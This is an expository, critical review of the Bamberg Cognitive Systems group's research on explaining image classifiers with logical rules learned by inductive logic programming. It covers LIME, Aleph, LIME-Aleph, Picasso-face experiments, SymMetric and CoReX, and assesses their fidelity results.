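# Relational rules as explanations of image classifiers: the work of Ute Schmid's group with inductive logic programming

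## Background: LIME, inductive logic programming and what highlighting leaves out

An image classifier assigns a picture to a class, such as "house" or "tower". Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are built from stacked layers. Each layer slides small grids of learned numbers over the output of the layer before it. Early layers respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later ones to whole objects. Such a network is called a black-box classifier because people cannot read the reason for a decision from those numbers. One way to get reasons is to replace the network with an inherently interpretable model, such as a short rule set, which makes decisions in a form people can read. The other is to use a post-hoc explanation, which describes a finished model without changing it.

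Ute Schmid's Cognitive Systems group at the University of Bamberg in Germany has worked since 2018 on post-hoc explanations using logical rules. The first paper, *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers with ILP* (Rabold, Siebers and Schmid, 2018), combined LIME, which finds the image parts that matter to a decision, with Aleph, which learns rules from examples. In a master's thesis from the same year, *Enriching LIME with Inductive Logic Programming*, Rabold argues against replacing the neural network with a readable learner, because this would lose the network's ability to extract its own features from raw data. Critics of post-hoc explanation dispute that premise.

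### What a highlighted picture cannot express

Post-hoc explanations of an image classifier's decision usually highlight the parts of the image that influenced it. *Relational Explanations for Visual Domains*, Rabold's (2024) Bamberg dissertation, recounts an experiment in which the inventors of LIME trained a network to tell wolves from huskies on pictures where only the wolves had snow around them. The network learned to detect snow. Highlighting is enough for this kind of error, because the fault is entirely that the network relies on the presence of one thing.

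*Enriching Visual with Verbal Explanations for Relational Concepts* (Rabold, Deininger and colleagues, 2019) describes cases where a classification depends on something other than whether a part of the image is present. When a network classifies emotions from faces, the emotion depends on whether an eye is wide open or its lid is tightened, but the highlighting is the same either way. Absence is even harder to show. A system may classify a person as harmless because the person holds no weapon, and a missing weapon has no pixels to highlight. (LIME can give a negative weight to something in the picture that counts against a class, such as a flower in the person's hand, but this doesn't show that something is missing.) Highlighting also leaves out relations. If a green block and a blue block are both highlighted, the class may require only that both be present, or it may require the green one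 to sit on the blue one.

Schmid's group illustrates the problem with two photographs, one of a house with three windows side by side and the other of a lighthouse with three windows one above another. Highlighting the windows gives similar explanations for both, because it doesn't show how the windows are arranged. What an explanation should include also depends on what the house is contrasted with. The arrangement of the windows matters if the contrast is a tower, but the presence of windows is enough to distinguish the house from a windowless shed.

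The group draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of cooperative conversation, under which a speaker should be truthful, informative, relevant and clear, and holds that highlighting fails on clarity.

Anyone looking at the highlighted photograph can see that the windows form a row, but they cannot tell whether the row made any difference to the classifier, which is what the explanation was meant to show. How often this matters in practice is less certain. Rabold's dissertation gives the examples of bone fractures, where a break in the neck of the femur may call for a prosthesis and one in the middle of the bone for a cast, and of blowholes in machine parts, whose position can decide whether a factory scraps the part. These examples serve only as motivation, since none of the dissertation's six test domains contains an X-ray or a machine part.

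### How LIME works on images

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* The method builds a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the black-box classifier. The surrogate is local, meaning that it has to match the classifier only on inputs close to the image being explained. LIME uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it works with any model that returns a score.

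1. Cut the image x into superpixels, connected patches of similar pixels. Represent the image by a list x′ with one entry per superpixel, every entry set to 1 for "present".
2. Make many altered copies. For each, pick a random subset of superpixels to keep and switch the others off. The result is a new list z′ of ones and zeros and a new image z.
3. Run the classifier f on each altered image and record its score f(z) for the class in question.
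4. Give each altered image a weight π according to how close it is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum g(z′) = w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … to the recorded scores, with no more than K of the weights w different from zero.

Switching off a superpixel means painting over it. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) gives the two usual options, which are to fill the patch with its own mean colour or with a fixed colour, grey by default. The choice matters because filling a patch of one flat colour with its mean colour leaves it unchanged, which would defeat the purpose for pictures made of single-coloured blocks.

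The fit in the last step minimises this loss:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over all altered copies. In each term, f(z) is the black box's score for the altered image and g(z′) is the surrogate's prediction from the list of ones and zeros, so the squared bracket measures the surrogate's error. The factor π(z) weights this error. Ribeiro and colleagues define it as exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance between the original and the altered image and σ is a width that the user chooses. An unaltered copy gets weight 1, a copy at distance σ about 0.37, and one at distance 2σ about 0.02. The 2019 Bamberg paper mistakenly calls π a distance. If π grew with distance, the most heavily altered copies would dominate the fit.

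To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects K superpixels with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those K by ordinary least squares. A weight is positive if the superpixel raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 to explain Google's Inception network, which took about ten minutes per image on the hardware of the time. LIME generates the altered copies of the image at random, so two runs on the same image can produce different weights.

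We could give two imaginary classifiers an image of a green block to the left of a blue one. The first returns 1 if a green block is left of a blue block and 0 otherwise. The second returns 1 if the image contains a green and a blue block anywhere and 0 otherwise. If we ignore the background, LIME can only switch the two blocks on and off. Both classifiers return 1 when both blocks are present and 0 when either or both are missing. LIME therefore collects the same data from the two classifiers and has to give the same explanation for both. (If each of the four combinations occurs once with equal π, each block gets a weight of one third.) More sampling doesn't help, because switching a patch off never moves it.

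LIME cannot capture the relation in this example for two reasons. Its weighted sum has a term for "green block present" and a term for "blue block present" but none for a statement about the pair, and its altered images hide parts without moving them. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME so that a decision tree could replace the weighted sum, but a tree over the same ones and zeros could not distinguish left from right either. They acknowledge the general limitation with a different example, noting that no list of present and absent superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A relational explanation needs altered images in which the parts change places, which the Bamberg group's LIME-Aleph supplies, and a language in which a statement can link one part to another.

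### Rules from examples: inductive logic programming

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is a form of machine learning that offers such a language. Most learning methods take a table with a row per example and a column per feature. In ILP, the data and the learned model are both sets of logical statements, and the system learns a relation (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020, *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*).

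A standard illustration is the concept "grandfather", which Rabold, Siebers and Schmid (2021) work through in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*. The system receives background knowledge, a stock of facts about a family. Some of them are:

```
male(ian).         parent(ian, tom).       parent(tom, kate).
male(alan).        parent(jodie, tom).     parent(tom, mat).
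female(jodie).     parent(alan, charlie).  parent(charlie, mat).
```

It also receives positive examples of the concept, such as grandfather(ian, kate) and grandfather(alan, mat), and negative examples, such as grandfather(alan, tom) and grandfather(jodie, mat). From these it is to learn:

```
grandfather(A, B) :- male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B).
```

The notation comes from the programming language Prolog. Names in lower case stand for particular people or properties, and capital letters are variables that can stand for anyone. The sign ":-" means "if" and the commas mean "and". So A is a grandfather of B if A is male, A is a parent of some C, and that C is a parent of B. The part before the ":-" is the head of the rule, and the part after it is the body. Each statement is a literal, and the whole rule is a clause.

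The variable C does what LIME's weights could not do. It occurs in two literals and so forces them to be about the same person. A rule about pictures works the same way. The 2019 Bamberg paper defines a stack with

```
stack(Stack) :- contains(Block1, Stack), contains(Block2, Stack), on(Block2, Block1).
```

where the first two literals say what is in the picture and the third says how those same two blocks stand to each other. A feature value is simply another literal, has_color(Block1, blue) for instance. Absence is expressible too. The arch in Rabold's dissertation is a structure with two supporting bricks that do not meet, and ILP systems usually treat as false whatever the facts do not support.

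A learned rule is a global explanation because it covers every case of the concept. Replacing its variables with names turns it into a local explanation, such as "Ian is Kate's grandfather because he is male and is a parent of Tom, who is a parent of Kate." Whether people understand such rules better than pictures has to be tested in experiments.

The learned rules succeed if, together with the background knowledge, they logically entail every positive example and no negative example. Rabold's dissertation also requires that the background knowledge alone does not already entail the positives or contradict the negatives. Cropper and Dumančić state the goal more loosely, as entailing as many positives and as few negatives as possible, which is more realistic when some of the labels may be wrong.

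### How Aleph finds a rule

Most of the Bamberg work uses Aleph, Ashwin Srinivasan's ILP system, which grew out of a project that he and Rui Camacho began at Oxford in 1993. In *The Aleph Manual*, Srinivasan describes a four-step loop.

Aleph first picks a positive example, say grandfather(ian, kate). It then builds the bottom clause, which is the most specific clause that entails this example. The body of this clause contains everything in the background knowledge about Ian, Kate and the people connected to them, within limits set by the user, with variables in place of the names. It will include male(A), parent(A, C) and parent(C, B), but also incidental literals such as female(B), because Kate happens to be female. Aleph then searches for the best-scoring more general clause made from a subset of these literals. It adds that clause to the theory, removes the positive examples that the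 clause covers, and repeats the process with one of the remaining examples until none are left.

By default, a clause's score is P − N, the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of negative ones. Some candidate clauses for the four grandfather examples above score as follows.

| Body of the clause | Positives | Negatives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| male(A) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
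| parent(A, C), parent(C, B) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B), female(B) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| male(A), parent(A, C), parent(C, B) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| male(A), parent(C, B), parent(D, C) | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The rule in the last row fits all four examples, but it is wrong, because it makes any man a grandfather of anyone who has a grandparent. One more negative example, grandfather(tom, kate), would eliminate it. So would restricting how variables may enter a clause, which Aleph's users do with "mode declarations". A perfect fit to a handful of examples is therefore weak evidence that a rule is the right one.

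By default, Aleph rejects any clause that covers a negative example or has more than four literals. Users can relax both limits. The correct grandfather rule has exactly four literals, counting its head. If the search finds no acceptable clause, Aleph stores the example itself as a fact, so the theory still meets both conditions but explains nothing.

Aleph's basic search starts from the most general clause, the bare head, and adds one literal at a time, trying shorter clauses before longer ones. Srinivasan calls this "a fairly standard general-to-specific search". The bottom clause only marks where the search must end. *Learning Phonotactics Using ILP* (2007) describes the same space, with the empty-bodied clause at one end and the bottom clause at the other. Among the Bamberg texts, Rabold (2024) gives the direction correctly, but Rabold and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Aleph proceeds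 from specific to general. The mix-up probably comes from the third step, where Aleph looks for a clause more general than the bottom clause but doesn't start from it.

Aleph tries short clauses first and replaces its best clause only with one that scores higher, so its explanations tend to leave out conditions that aren't needed to exclude the negative examples. If none of the negative pictures in the house example had windows, "contains a window" would already earn the full score, and the rule would not include the condition that the windows form a row. A relation appears in the rule only if some negative example has the same parts in a different arrangement.

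Aleph also cannot learn directly from pixels. A person or another program has to describe each image in facts, such as contains(Example, Part) and isa(Part, nose), which *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* (2021) uses for faces. If people label the images as positive or negative, the learned rule describes the concept, but if a black-box classifier labels them, the rule becomes a surrogate for that classifier and is judged by its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two give the same answer.

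## 2018 and 2019: LIME combined with Aleph

The facts and labels that Aleph needs are not easy to get from photographs, so for their 2018 paper Rabold and colleagues wrote a program that draws simple black-and-white pictures of invented "ancient graves", each a ring of stones. According to Rabold's dissertation, the program sets four properties at random: the ring is narrow or round, its corner stones are thick or normal, it faces north or west, and it has many stones or few.

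Three rules define an iron-age grave, one for each pair of the properties narrow, thick-cornered and north-facing. A grave is therefore iron-age if it has at least two of these properties and Viking otherwise. The number of stones does not matter. This structure comes from a 1978 psychology experiment on how people learn categories. Highlighting parts of the image would not help here, because narrowness is a property of the whole ring, so the whole ring would be highlighted.

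Rabold and colleagues did not use a classifier in this experiment. The labels came from the three construction rules instead of a network's output, and the facts came from the drawing program. The experiment can therefore show whether Aleph recovers known rules from perfect labels and descriptions, but not whether its rules would match a real network. From LIME, they kept only the idea of giving more weight to images that resemble the one being explained. Instead of LIME's altered copies, they used ten iron-age and ten Viking graves for each explanation, including the grave to be explained.

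The first grave was narrow, thick-cornered and north-facing, with few stones. Aleph returned a single rule:

```
iron(X) :- north(X).
```

For a similar grave with many stones, Aleph returned this rule and a second one, "iron if narrow and thick". It returned the same two rules for a Viking grave, where Rabold reads them as a list of what the grave lacks.

"Iron if north" is too general. The three relevant properties can combine in eight ways, and the rule is correct for six of them. Adding "iron if narrow and thick" raises this to seven, leaving an error on round, north-facing graves with normal corner stones. If the eight combinations are equally likely, a quarter of Viking graves face north, and a sample of ten Viking graves has only about a 6% chance of including none that do. Since Aleph learned the rule in all three runs, it probably accepted the rule even though it covered some Viking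 graves, unless the runs shared a sample with no north-facing Viking graves. The way the group scored clauses makes this plausible.

### Giving nearby examples more weight

Aleph's default score, P − N, counts all examples equally. Rabold and colleagues replaced it with a cost in which an example e at distance d(e) from the image being explained has the weight

c(e) = 1/(1 + d(e))²

Aleph looks for the clause with the lowest cost, which is the total weight of the negative examples the clause covers minus the total weight of the positive ones. The group measured the distance between two images pixel by pixel. Two thin drawings of the same grave barely overlap if one is shifted by a few pixels, so the group shrank the images before comparing them.

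Two imaginary clauses show the effect:

| | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Default score | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 1 | at distances 0 and 1 | at distance 3 | 2 − 1 = 1 | −1 − 0.25 + 0.0625 = −1.1875 |
| Clause 2 | three at distance 3 | none | 3 | −3 × 0.0625 = −0.1875 |

The default score selects clause 2, while the weighted cost selects clause 1. Clause 1 is the better local explanation, since clause 2 doesn't cover the image at distance 0, which is the one being explained. However, clause 1 is wrong about a more distant image, and a reader can't tell from the clause how far it can be trusted. The weights also fall quickly with distance. An example at distance 9 has a weight of 0.01, so the explained image counts as much as a hundred such examples. The choice of rule can therefore depend on the units in which distance is measured.

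### Graves with growing stones

A second version of the graves tested relations. The program placed a row of five stones inside the ring and gave each stone one of five sizes at random. A grave was now iron-age if three neighbouring stones increased in size from west to east. For a grave whose stones were medium, smallest, smallest, small and largest, Aleph learned two rules. One classifies a grave as iron-age if its second, third and fourth stones increase in size, which is exactly one of the construction rules. The other requires only that the third stone be smaller than both the fourth and the fifth.

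The rule about the last three stones is too loose, because it leaves the order of the fourth and fifth stones open. Rabold instead calls it a possible over-specification, which would make it too strict. The rule covers the row medium, medium, small, largest, large, in which no three neighbouring stones increase in size. The two rules together also miss any grave in which only the first three stones increase in size. Aleph correctly ignored the four properties of the ring, which no longer mattered, but twenty examples were too few to determine the definition, even with perfect facts and labels.

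### A goldfish and a school bus

Rabold's master's thesis, also from 2018, applied the approach to a real network, Inception V3, which sorts photographs into about 1,000 classes. Rabold used one photograph of a goldfish and one of a school bus, and the network gave the correct class a score above 0.99 for both.

As in LIME, the program made 200 versions of each photograph by painting over random superpixels with their mean colour. A version became a positive example if the network's score for the original class was at least 0.25, and a negative example otherwise. The facts listed the number, size and nearest colour name of each superpixel still visible. Later runs added the spatial relations "left of" and "top of", as well as names and relations that a person had entered on a purpose-built website.

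Rabold also changed the cost function. In the thesis, an example gets more weight when more of the picture is hidden, especially if the hidden patches differ strongly in colour from the picture's average. The reasoning is that if the network still returns "goldfish" when most of the photograph is hidden, whatever remains must be important. LIME does the opposite and favours versions close to the original. Rabold writes that his weighting gave better results but gives no comparison. He also multiplied the weight of negative examples by ten to keep rules from covering too many of them.

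The table compares the rules with the network on the same altered images that Aleph learned from. "Always yes" is the agreement a rule would have if it assigned the original class to every image.

| Photograph and facts | Images | Rules | Rules with a spatial relation | Agreement | Always yes | Negatives caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, automatic facts | 200 | 6 | not available | 95% | 93% | 4 of 14 |
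| Goldfish, plus spatial relations | 100 | 5 | 1 | 96% | 91% | 5 of 9 |
| Goldfish, plus human labels | 200 | 8 | 0 | 94.5% | 91% | 7 of 18 |
| Bus, automatic facts | 200 | 11 | not available | 97.5% | 88% | 19 of 24 |
| Bus, plus spatial relations and human labels | 200 | 9 | 1 | 96% | 88% | 16 of 24 |

The 95% for the first goldfish run is only slightly better than always predicting "goldfish", because the network returned that label in 93% of cases. The rules missed ten of the fourteen cases in which it didn't. Those cases matter most to an explanation, since they show what the network needs to recognize a goldfish. The low threshold of 0.25 partly explains the imbalance, as Rabold acknowledges.

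The bus rules matched the network much better, but they are hard to read. Nine of the eleven rules refer to at least one superpixel by number, so a reader needs a numbered picture to understand a condition such as "patch 42 and patch 55 are visible". Rabold concedes that a single rule may be comprehensible while the full set contains too many concepts.

Human labels helped with this. In the labelled run, the first goldfish rule was that the picture contains the eye. All 105 versions with a visible eye counted as goldfish, compared with 77 of the 95 with the eye hidden. So the eye affected Inception's output, although most versions still counted as goldfish without it.

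In the three runs where Aleph could use spatial relations, only two of the 22 rules contained one. A goldfish rule required a chocolate-coloured patch with another patch to its left, and a bus rule required a patch above part of the back windows. Rabold suggests that relations may matter more for the bus than for the fish, and that human labels may replace them in the rules.

However, neither rule is evidence that the network responds to how patches are arranged. The altered images hide patches without moving them, and the facts include a relation exactly when both of its patches are visible. "A patch to the left of a chocolate-coloured one" is therefore only a short way of listing certain pairs of visible patches. A more expressive rule language doesn't provide the missing evidence as long as the images are altered as in LIME.

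### Swapping parts instead of hiding them

In 2019, Rabold and colleagues changed the altered images themselves. Their method, LIME-Aleph, moves parts around in the picture and works as follows:

1. Run ordinary LIME on the image and keep the k superpixels with the highest weights.
2. Describe each of these superpixels, for example by its colour, and list every relation that holds between two of them.
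3. Store the original image and its description as the first positive example.
4. Take each relation in turn and swap its two superpixels in the image. Reverse the relation in the description, and recalculate any other relations that the swap has changed.
5. Run the classifier on the new image. If the score reaches a threshold θ, store the image's description as a positive example, and otherwise as a negative one.
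6. Give all the examples to Aleph.

A swap can distinguish the two imaginary green-and-blue classifiers that LIME cannot, because swapping changes the output of only the classifier that requires green on the left.

The method's name has caused some confusion because Shakerin and Gupta (2018), in *Induction of Non-Monotonic Logic Programs to Explain Boosted Tree Models Using LIME*, also gave the name LIME-ALEPH to a baseline in their separate work on tabular data. In that baseline, LIME picks out the relevant entries in each row before Aleph learns rules. They aimed to explain XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees. Their own method, LIME-FOLD, averaged 91% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 87% for the baseline.

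### Two experiments with blocks

The Bamberg group tested the swapping method on 32 × 32 pixel images divided into a grid of 64 equal squares. The background is red, and the blocks are cyan, green or blue squares that each fill one cell. This time the classifier was a real black box, a small convolutional network that the group trained from scratch for each concept. They left out pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values and would have lost some information about where each block is.

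The first concept was "a green block is left of a blue block". The network reached 93.47% accuracy on validation images. For the explanation, the group set θ to 0.8 and k to 3, enough to cover the two blocks and one patch of background. LIME-Aleph produced three positive and four negative examples, from which Aleph learned the correct rule that an image belongs to the concept if it has a green part to the left of a blue part.

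A second image gave an equivalent rule. This is the clearest success of the early work, since the rule includes the relation and leaves out the background patch. The rule still doesn't fully describe the network, because it is correct for every image, while the network was wrong on about 6.5% of the validation images.

A perfect score on the seven examples also covers at most four distinct images, counting the original. This follows from the printed algorithm, which makes one swap per relation. Three parts allow only three different swaps, but every pair of parts has at least two relations, because "A is left of B" comes with "B is right of A", so the algorithm makes each swap at least twice. Three pairs with two relations each give six altered examples, and the original makes seven.

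The second concept was a "tower", with a blue block at the bottom and a green and a cyan block stacked directly on it in either order. The network was more accurate here, at 98.70%, but the explanation was worse. With k = 3, LIME-Aleph produced five positive and six negative examples, and Aleph learned a rule that fits nine of the eleven (81.82%). The rule requires only a cyan block directly on top of another part of any colour.

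A stack of blue on cyan on green satisfies this rule but is not a tower, because the blue block is at the top. This stack probably accounts for both errors. Again there can be only four distinct images, and the reported numbers fit an original tower with green on top, cyan in the middle and blue at the bottom. Swapping its green and blue blocks produces the false tower, and the algorithm makes that swap twice, once for "top of" and once for "bottom of". If this reconstruction is right, "cyan is somewhere above blue" would have fitted all eleven examples, and it is unclear why Aleph didn't return it.

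Aleph returned that rule when the group raised k to 4, which added a patch of background. But the rule is too general as well. Swapping the green block with the background patch destroys the tower but leaves the cyan block above the blue one, so the rule should fail on one of the images it was learned from, unless the network misclassified that image. In his dissertation, Rabold suggests reading the two tower rules together. But neither rule mentions the green block, so an image with a cyan block on a blue one and the green block in a far corner still satisfies both.

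The choice of k is a weakness. Rabold and colleagues could choose 3 because they knew how many blocks each picture contained, and they advise overestimating when the number is unknown. More parts allow more swaps, which gives Aleph more contrasts to learn from, but the tower experiment shows that a larger k doesn't guarantee a complete rule. In the dissertation, Rabold calls finding good settings an open problem.

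### Why the method needs a grid

LIME normally cuts an image along edges and changes of colour, which gives patches of irregular shape. Swapping two of these patches would cover parts of their neighbours and leave holes, and the classifier might react to this damage instead of the new arrangement. Rabold and colleagues therefore replaced LIME's usual segmentation with a grid whose cells match the blocks exactly. The cells all have the same size and shape, so swapping two of them leaves no gaps.

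Photographs have no such grid, and Rabold acknowledges in the dissertation that LIME-Aleph is therefore not generally applicable. To get around this, the 2019 paper proposes using the network's inner layers to locate small important regions, then laying a standard shape, such as a square or a circle, over each one. The group hoped to use this method to explain the difference between houses and towers in real photographs.

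Clean swaps would not be enough for that example. If the three selected parts are the three windows of the house, swapping any two of them still leaves three windows in a row, so the classifier's output should not change and Aleph would get no negative examples. Only swapping a window with a piece of wall could break up the row, so the method would again depend on LIME happening to select some background.

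## 2020 to 2024: rules built from concepts inside the network

In 2020, Rabold, Gesina Schwalbe and Schmid turned to the network's inner layers, but no longer to find regions to swap. *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP* dropped both LIME and the altered images. They wanted a global explanation instead of one for a single decision, and rules that mentioned noses and mouths instead of coloured patches, so they had to find such parts automatically.

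### The Picasso experiment

The group tested the method on generated "Picasso" faces. Their program takes photographs of faces, covers the features with a skin-like texture, and pastes in eyes, a nose and a mouth cut from other photographs. The features are in their usual places in the positive class and shuffled in the negative class. Both classes contain the same parts, so a network can't separate them based only on which parts are present.

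The classifiers were AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNeXt-50, three standard convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The group retrained their last layers on 18,002 Picasso faces. All three then classified more than 99% of 1,998 test faces correctly. The explanation took six steps:

1. Train detectors that find eyes, noses and mouths from the network's inner activations.
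2. Run the detectors on the test images. For each part, keep the largest connected area (the two largest for eyes) and use the middle of that area as the part's position.
3. Derive spatial relations from the positions. One part is "top of" another if it is higher and the sideways distance is at most twice the vertical distance. "Left of" works the same way, so a part can be both.
4. Select 50 images that the network accepts as faces and 50 that it rejects, taking those with scores closest to 0.5, the boundary between the classes.
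5. Label these images by the network's answers, whether or not the answers are correct.
6. Give the facts and labels to Aleph.

Step 1 is called concept embedding analysis. A layer of a convolutional network consists of filters, and each filter produces a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each place in the image. The responses of all filters at one place form a list v. A detector for a concept c has its own list of weights, v_c, and a threshold t_c, and it reports the concept wherever

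⟨v_c, v⟩ > t_c

The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The Bamberg detectors apply this test to a window of neighbouring places, so that a whole nose can fit inside. Training a detector does not change the network, so if such a simple test finds noses, the network's activations must contain information about noses.

The group trained the detectors on 452 faces in which the eyes, nose and mouth were marked, and tested them on another 48. Repeated training runs gave different weights, so the group averaged 15 detectors for each concept. Even so, the detectors were imprecise. The usual measure is the area shared by the detected and true regions divided by the total area they cover. The best detectors all scored above 0.22, some only slightly. For two regions of equal size, a score of 0.22 means they share a little over a third of their area.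 This may be good enough, because the rules need only a rough position for each part.

A more serious limitation is that a detector doesn't show whether the network uses what the detector finds. The detectors worked best in earlier layers, but the group had retrained only the last two convolutional layers or blocks and the layers after them. In AlexNet, for example, the best detectors for noses and mouths used features that the network had before the group trained it on Picasso faces.

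### The rules

For VGG16, Aleph learned a single rule:

```
face(F) :- contains(F, A), isa(A, nose), contains(F, B), isa(B, mouth),
           top_of(A, B), contains(F, C), top_of(C, A).
```

Under the rule, an image is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and a third part above the nose, which can only be an eye. The rule doesn't mention the other eye, but it doesn't need to if shuffling only moves the four features among their four usual places. There are then twelve distinguishable arrangements, and only the correct one satisfies the rule.

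The rule for ResNeXt was the same. The AlexNet rule instead requires a part that is above the mouth and both above and to the left of the nose. With the everyday meaning of "left of", this rule would also accept a face with the nose and mouth swapped. If all eleven wrong arrangements are equally common, the test set should contain about 90 such faces, yet the rule disagreed with AlexNet on only 19 images. The definition of "left of" probably explains this, because an eye is so far above the mouth's usual place that it rarely counts as left of a nose put there. A reader who doesn't know this definition would misunderstand the rule.

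### What 99% fidelity shows

Rabold's dissertation gives the formula for fidelity:

fidelity = (1/|E|) · Σ I(f(e) = g(e))

Here E is the set of test images, f(e) is the network's answer for image e, and g(e) is the answer of the rules. I is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. Fidelity was 99.60% for VGG16, 99.05% for AlexNet and 99.75% for ResNeXt, which means 8, 19 and 5 disagreements among the 1,998 test images. (The 100 images that Aleph learned from came from the same set.)

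Any correct definition of a face would have scored about as well, so these figures are not strong evidence that the rules describe the networks. If g gave the true class of every image, it would agree with a network exactly when the network was right. Its fidelity would then equal the network's accuracy, however the network reached its answers, and that accuracy was above 99% for all three networks.

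A network might instead check for a nose in the middle of the picture and a mouth near the bottom, without comparing their positions. If the faces are always in about the same place, this network would classify them as well as one that compares positions, and the Bamberg method would explain it with the same relational rule. Aleph could not have found this alternative, because its facts included relations between parts but not their positions in the picture. Shifting whole faces to one side would distinguish the two explanations, because it changes the parts' positions but not the relations between them.

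The images that a network misclassifies are more informative, because on them a correct definition of the class and a faithful surrogate for the network give different labels. Each network made fewer than 20 errors, and the group reported fidelity only for the whole test set. The group chose images near the decision boundary to give Aleph the difficult cases, but the networks produced so few intermediate scores that the 100 selected images included some with scores of 0 and 1.

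The group also notes that its method assumes exactly one nose, one mouth and two eyes per picture, all of roughly constant size, and that it did not check whether these features cover everything the networks use to classify a picture. It suggests starting with many more concepts and letting Aleph discard the irrelevant ones.

### SymMetric: fewer labels

Marking the parts in hundreds of training images takes a lot of work. In *A Neural-Symbolic Approach for Explanation Generation Based on Sub-concept Detection* (2022), Rabold proposed SymMetric, which needs only a few labels from a user. With this method, Rabold returned to local explanations, which explain how a network classified a single image.

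In his example, a network distinguishes cats from dogs, and the user wants to know why it classified a certain picture as a cat. SymMetric selects 20 cat pictures that produce similar activations near the end of the network. A highlighting method called Grad-CAM then picks the ten most important patches in each picture. The user labels patches as eye, ear or whiskers in only four of the pictures, skipping any that fit none of these names, so they give at most 40 labels.

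Metric learning extends the labels to the other pictures. It learns a distance measure between activations that puts patches with the same label close together and patches with different labels far apart. SymMetric then searches each unlabelled picture for the place most similar to the typical eye, ear or whiskers.

Rabold found that metric learning raised the average similarity of the best matches from 0.31 to 0.35 for eyes, from 0.33 to 0.34 for ears and from 0.25 to 0.29 for whiskers. These gains are small compared with the standard deviation between pictures, which was about 0.1 for eyes and ears. They also don't show that SymMetric found more real eyes, because metric learning is designed to pull activations together and can raise similarity even when the method picks the wrong place. Counting how often the chosen patch contained an eye would have been a better test. Rabold went back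 to the Picasso faces to demonstrate relational rules.

### CoReX: concepts that nobody chose in advance

In both methods, people decide which concepts a rule can mention. CoReX, short for "concept- and relation-based explainer", takes its concepts from the network instead. Finzel, Hilme and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Telling More with Concepts and Relations*.

CoReX finds concepts with concept relevance propagation, a method by Reduan Achtibat and colleagues. The method starts with the network's score for a class and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its share of the score, called relevance, among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a neuron has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 6 and 2. Relevance can be negative if an input counted against the class. To show where in the image one filter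 mattered, the method blocks all the other filters in the same layer and continues down to the pixels.

CoReX treats each filter in the last convolutional layer as one concept. The study used two networks, VGG16, which has 512 such filters, and ResNet50, which has 2,048. For each image, CoReX keeps the filters whose relevance exceeds a threshold, outlines the area where each one was relevant, and computes the spatial relations between these areas, including left and right, eight compass directions, overlap, containment and closeness. Aleph then learns rules from these facts and the network's outputs.

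The rules refer to concepts by number, as in "Face, if concept 357 above of concept 407". People name the concepts afterwards by looking at the images in which the corresponding filter mattered most. With names added, a rule for teapots might be that a spout is to the right of a handle, which is true of teapots that face right.

Finzel and colleagues tested CoReX on Picasso faces, on photographs of people labelled female or male (the Adience dataset), on teapots and vases from ImageNet, and on microscope images of cancerous and other colon tissue (PathMNIST). They learned separate rules for the network's training images and, except for the teapots and vases, for test images. Fidelity was between 98.6% and 100%.

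The results on the Adience test images seem to answer the objection to the Picasso result. The network misclassified 57 of these 400 photographs, and the rules for "female" agreed with the network on 399. The rules therefore repeated at least 56 of the network's 57 mistakes, which a correct definition of the classes would not have done.

However, the group does not mention testing the rules on separate images, so fidelity seems to measure how well the rules fit the images they were learned from. A close fit would then be almost guaranteed. With the default settings that the group used, Aleph allows no errors on negative examples and stores any positive examples not covered by a rule as facts, so it would fit random labels nearly as well.

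The facts may also partly reveal the network's classification, because the relevance values of all the filters add up to roughly the network's score for the class. This could be why Popper, another ILP system the group tried, matched the Adience network's classification on at least 99.75% of images in one setting while using only two or three of the 512 filters.

The rules are less convincing on the Picasso faces, where the right answer is known. The most general rule Aleph learned from the training images covered only 44 of the 257 images the network accepted as faces. The full set of rules used 44 filters. A single rule was enough in 2020, when people supplied the three right concepts. Popper's fidelity on the Picasso faces was only 85% to 89%.

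### Switching filters off

CoReX also includes a test in which the group switched off filters in the network, first those whose relevance was below the threshold and then also those that appear in Aleph's rules. If the network depends on the filters in the rules, its performance should fall in the second step. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's positive answers that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. A perfect score is 1.

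| Images | Filters in the rules | F1, irrelevant filters off | F1, rule filters off as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picasso, training | 44 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Picasso, test | 31 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Adience (female), training | 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Adience (female), test | 10 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Teapots, training | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Colon tissue, training | 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Colon tissue, test | 7 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

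Switching off the filters in the rules had a large effect on the Picasso faces. The network's score fell to 0.67, which a classifier would also get by answering "face" every time, so the network had lost most or all of its ability to tell the classes apart. The Adience network's score fell slightly with "female" as the target class and barely changed with "male". The scores did not change for teapots or vases and changed very little for colon tissue, so those networks could classify about as well without the concepts that supposedly explain their decisions.

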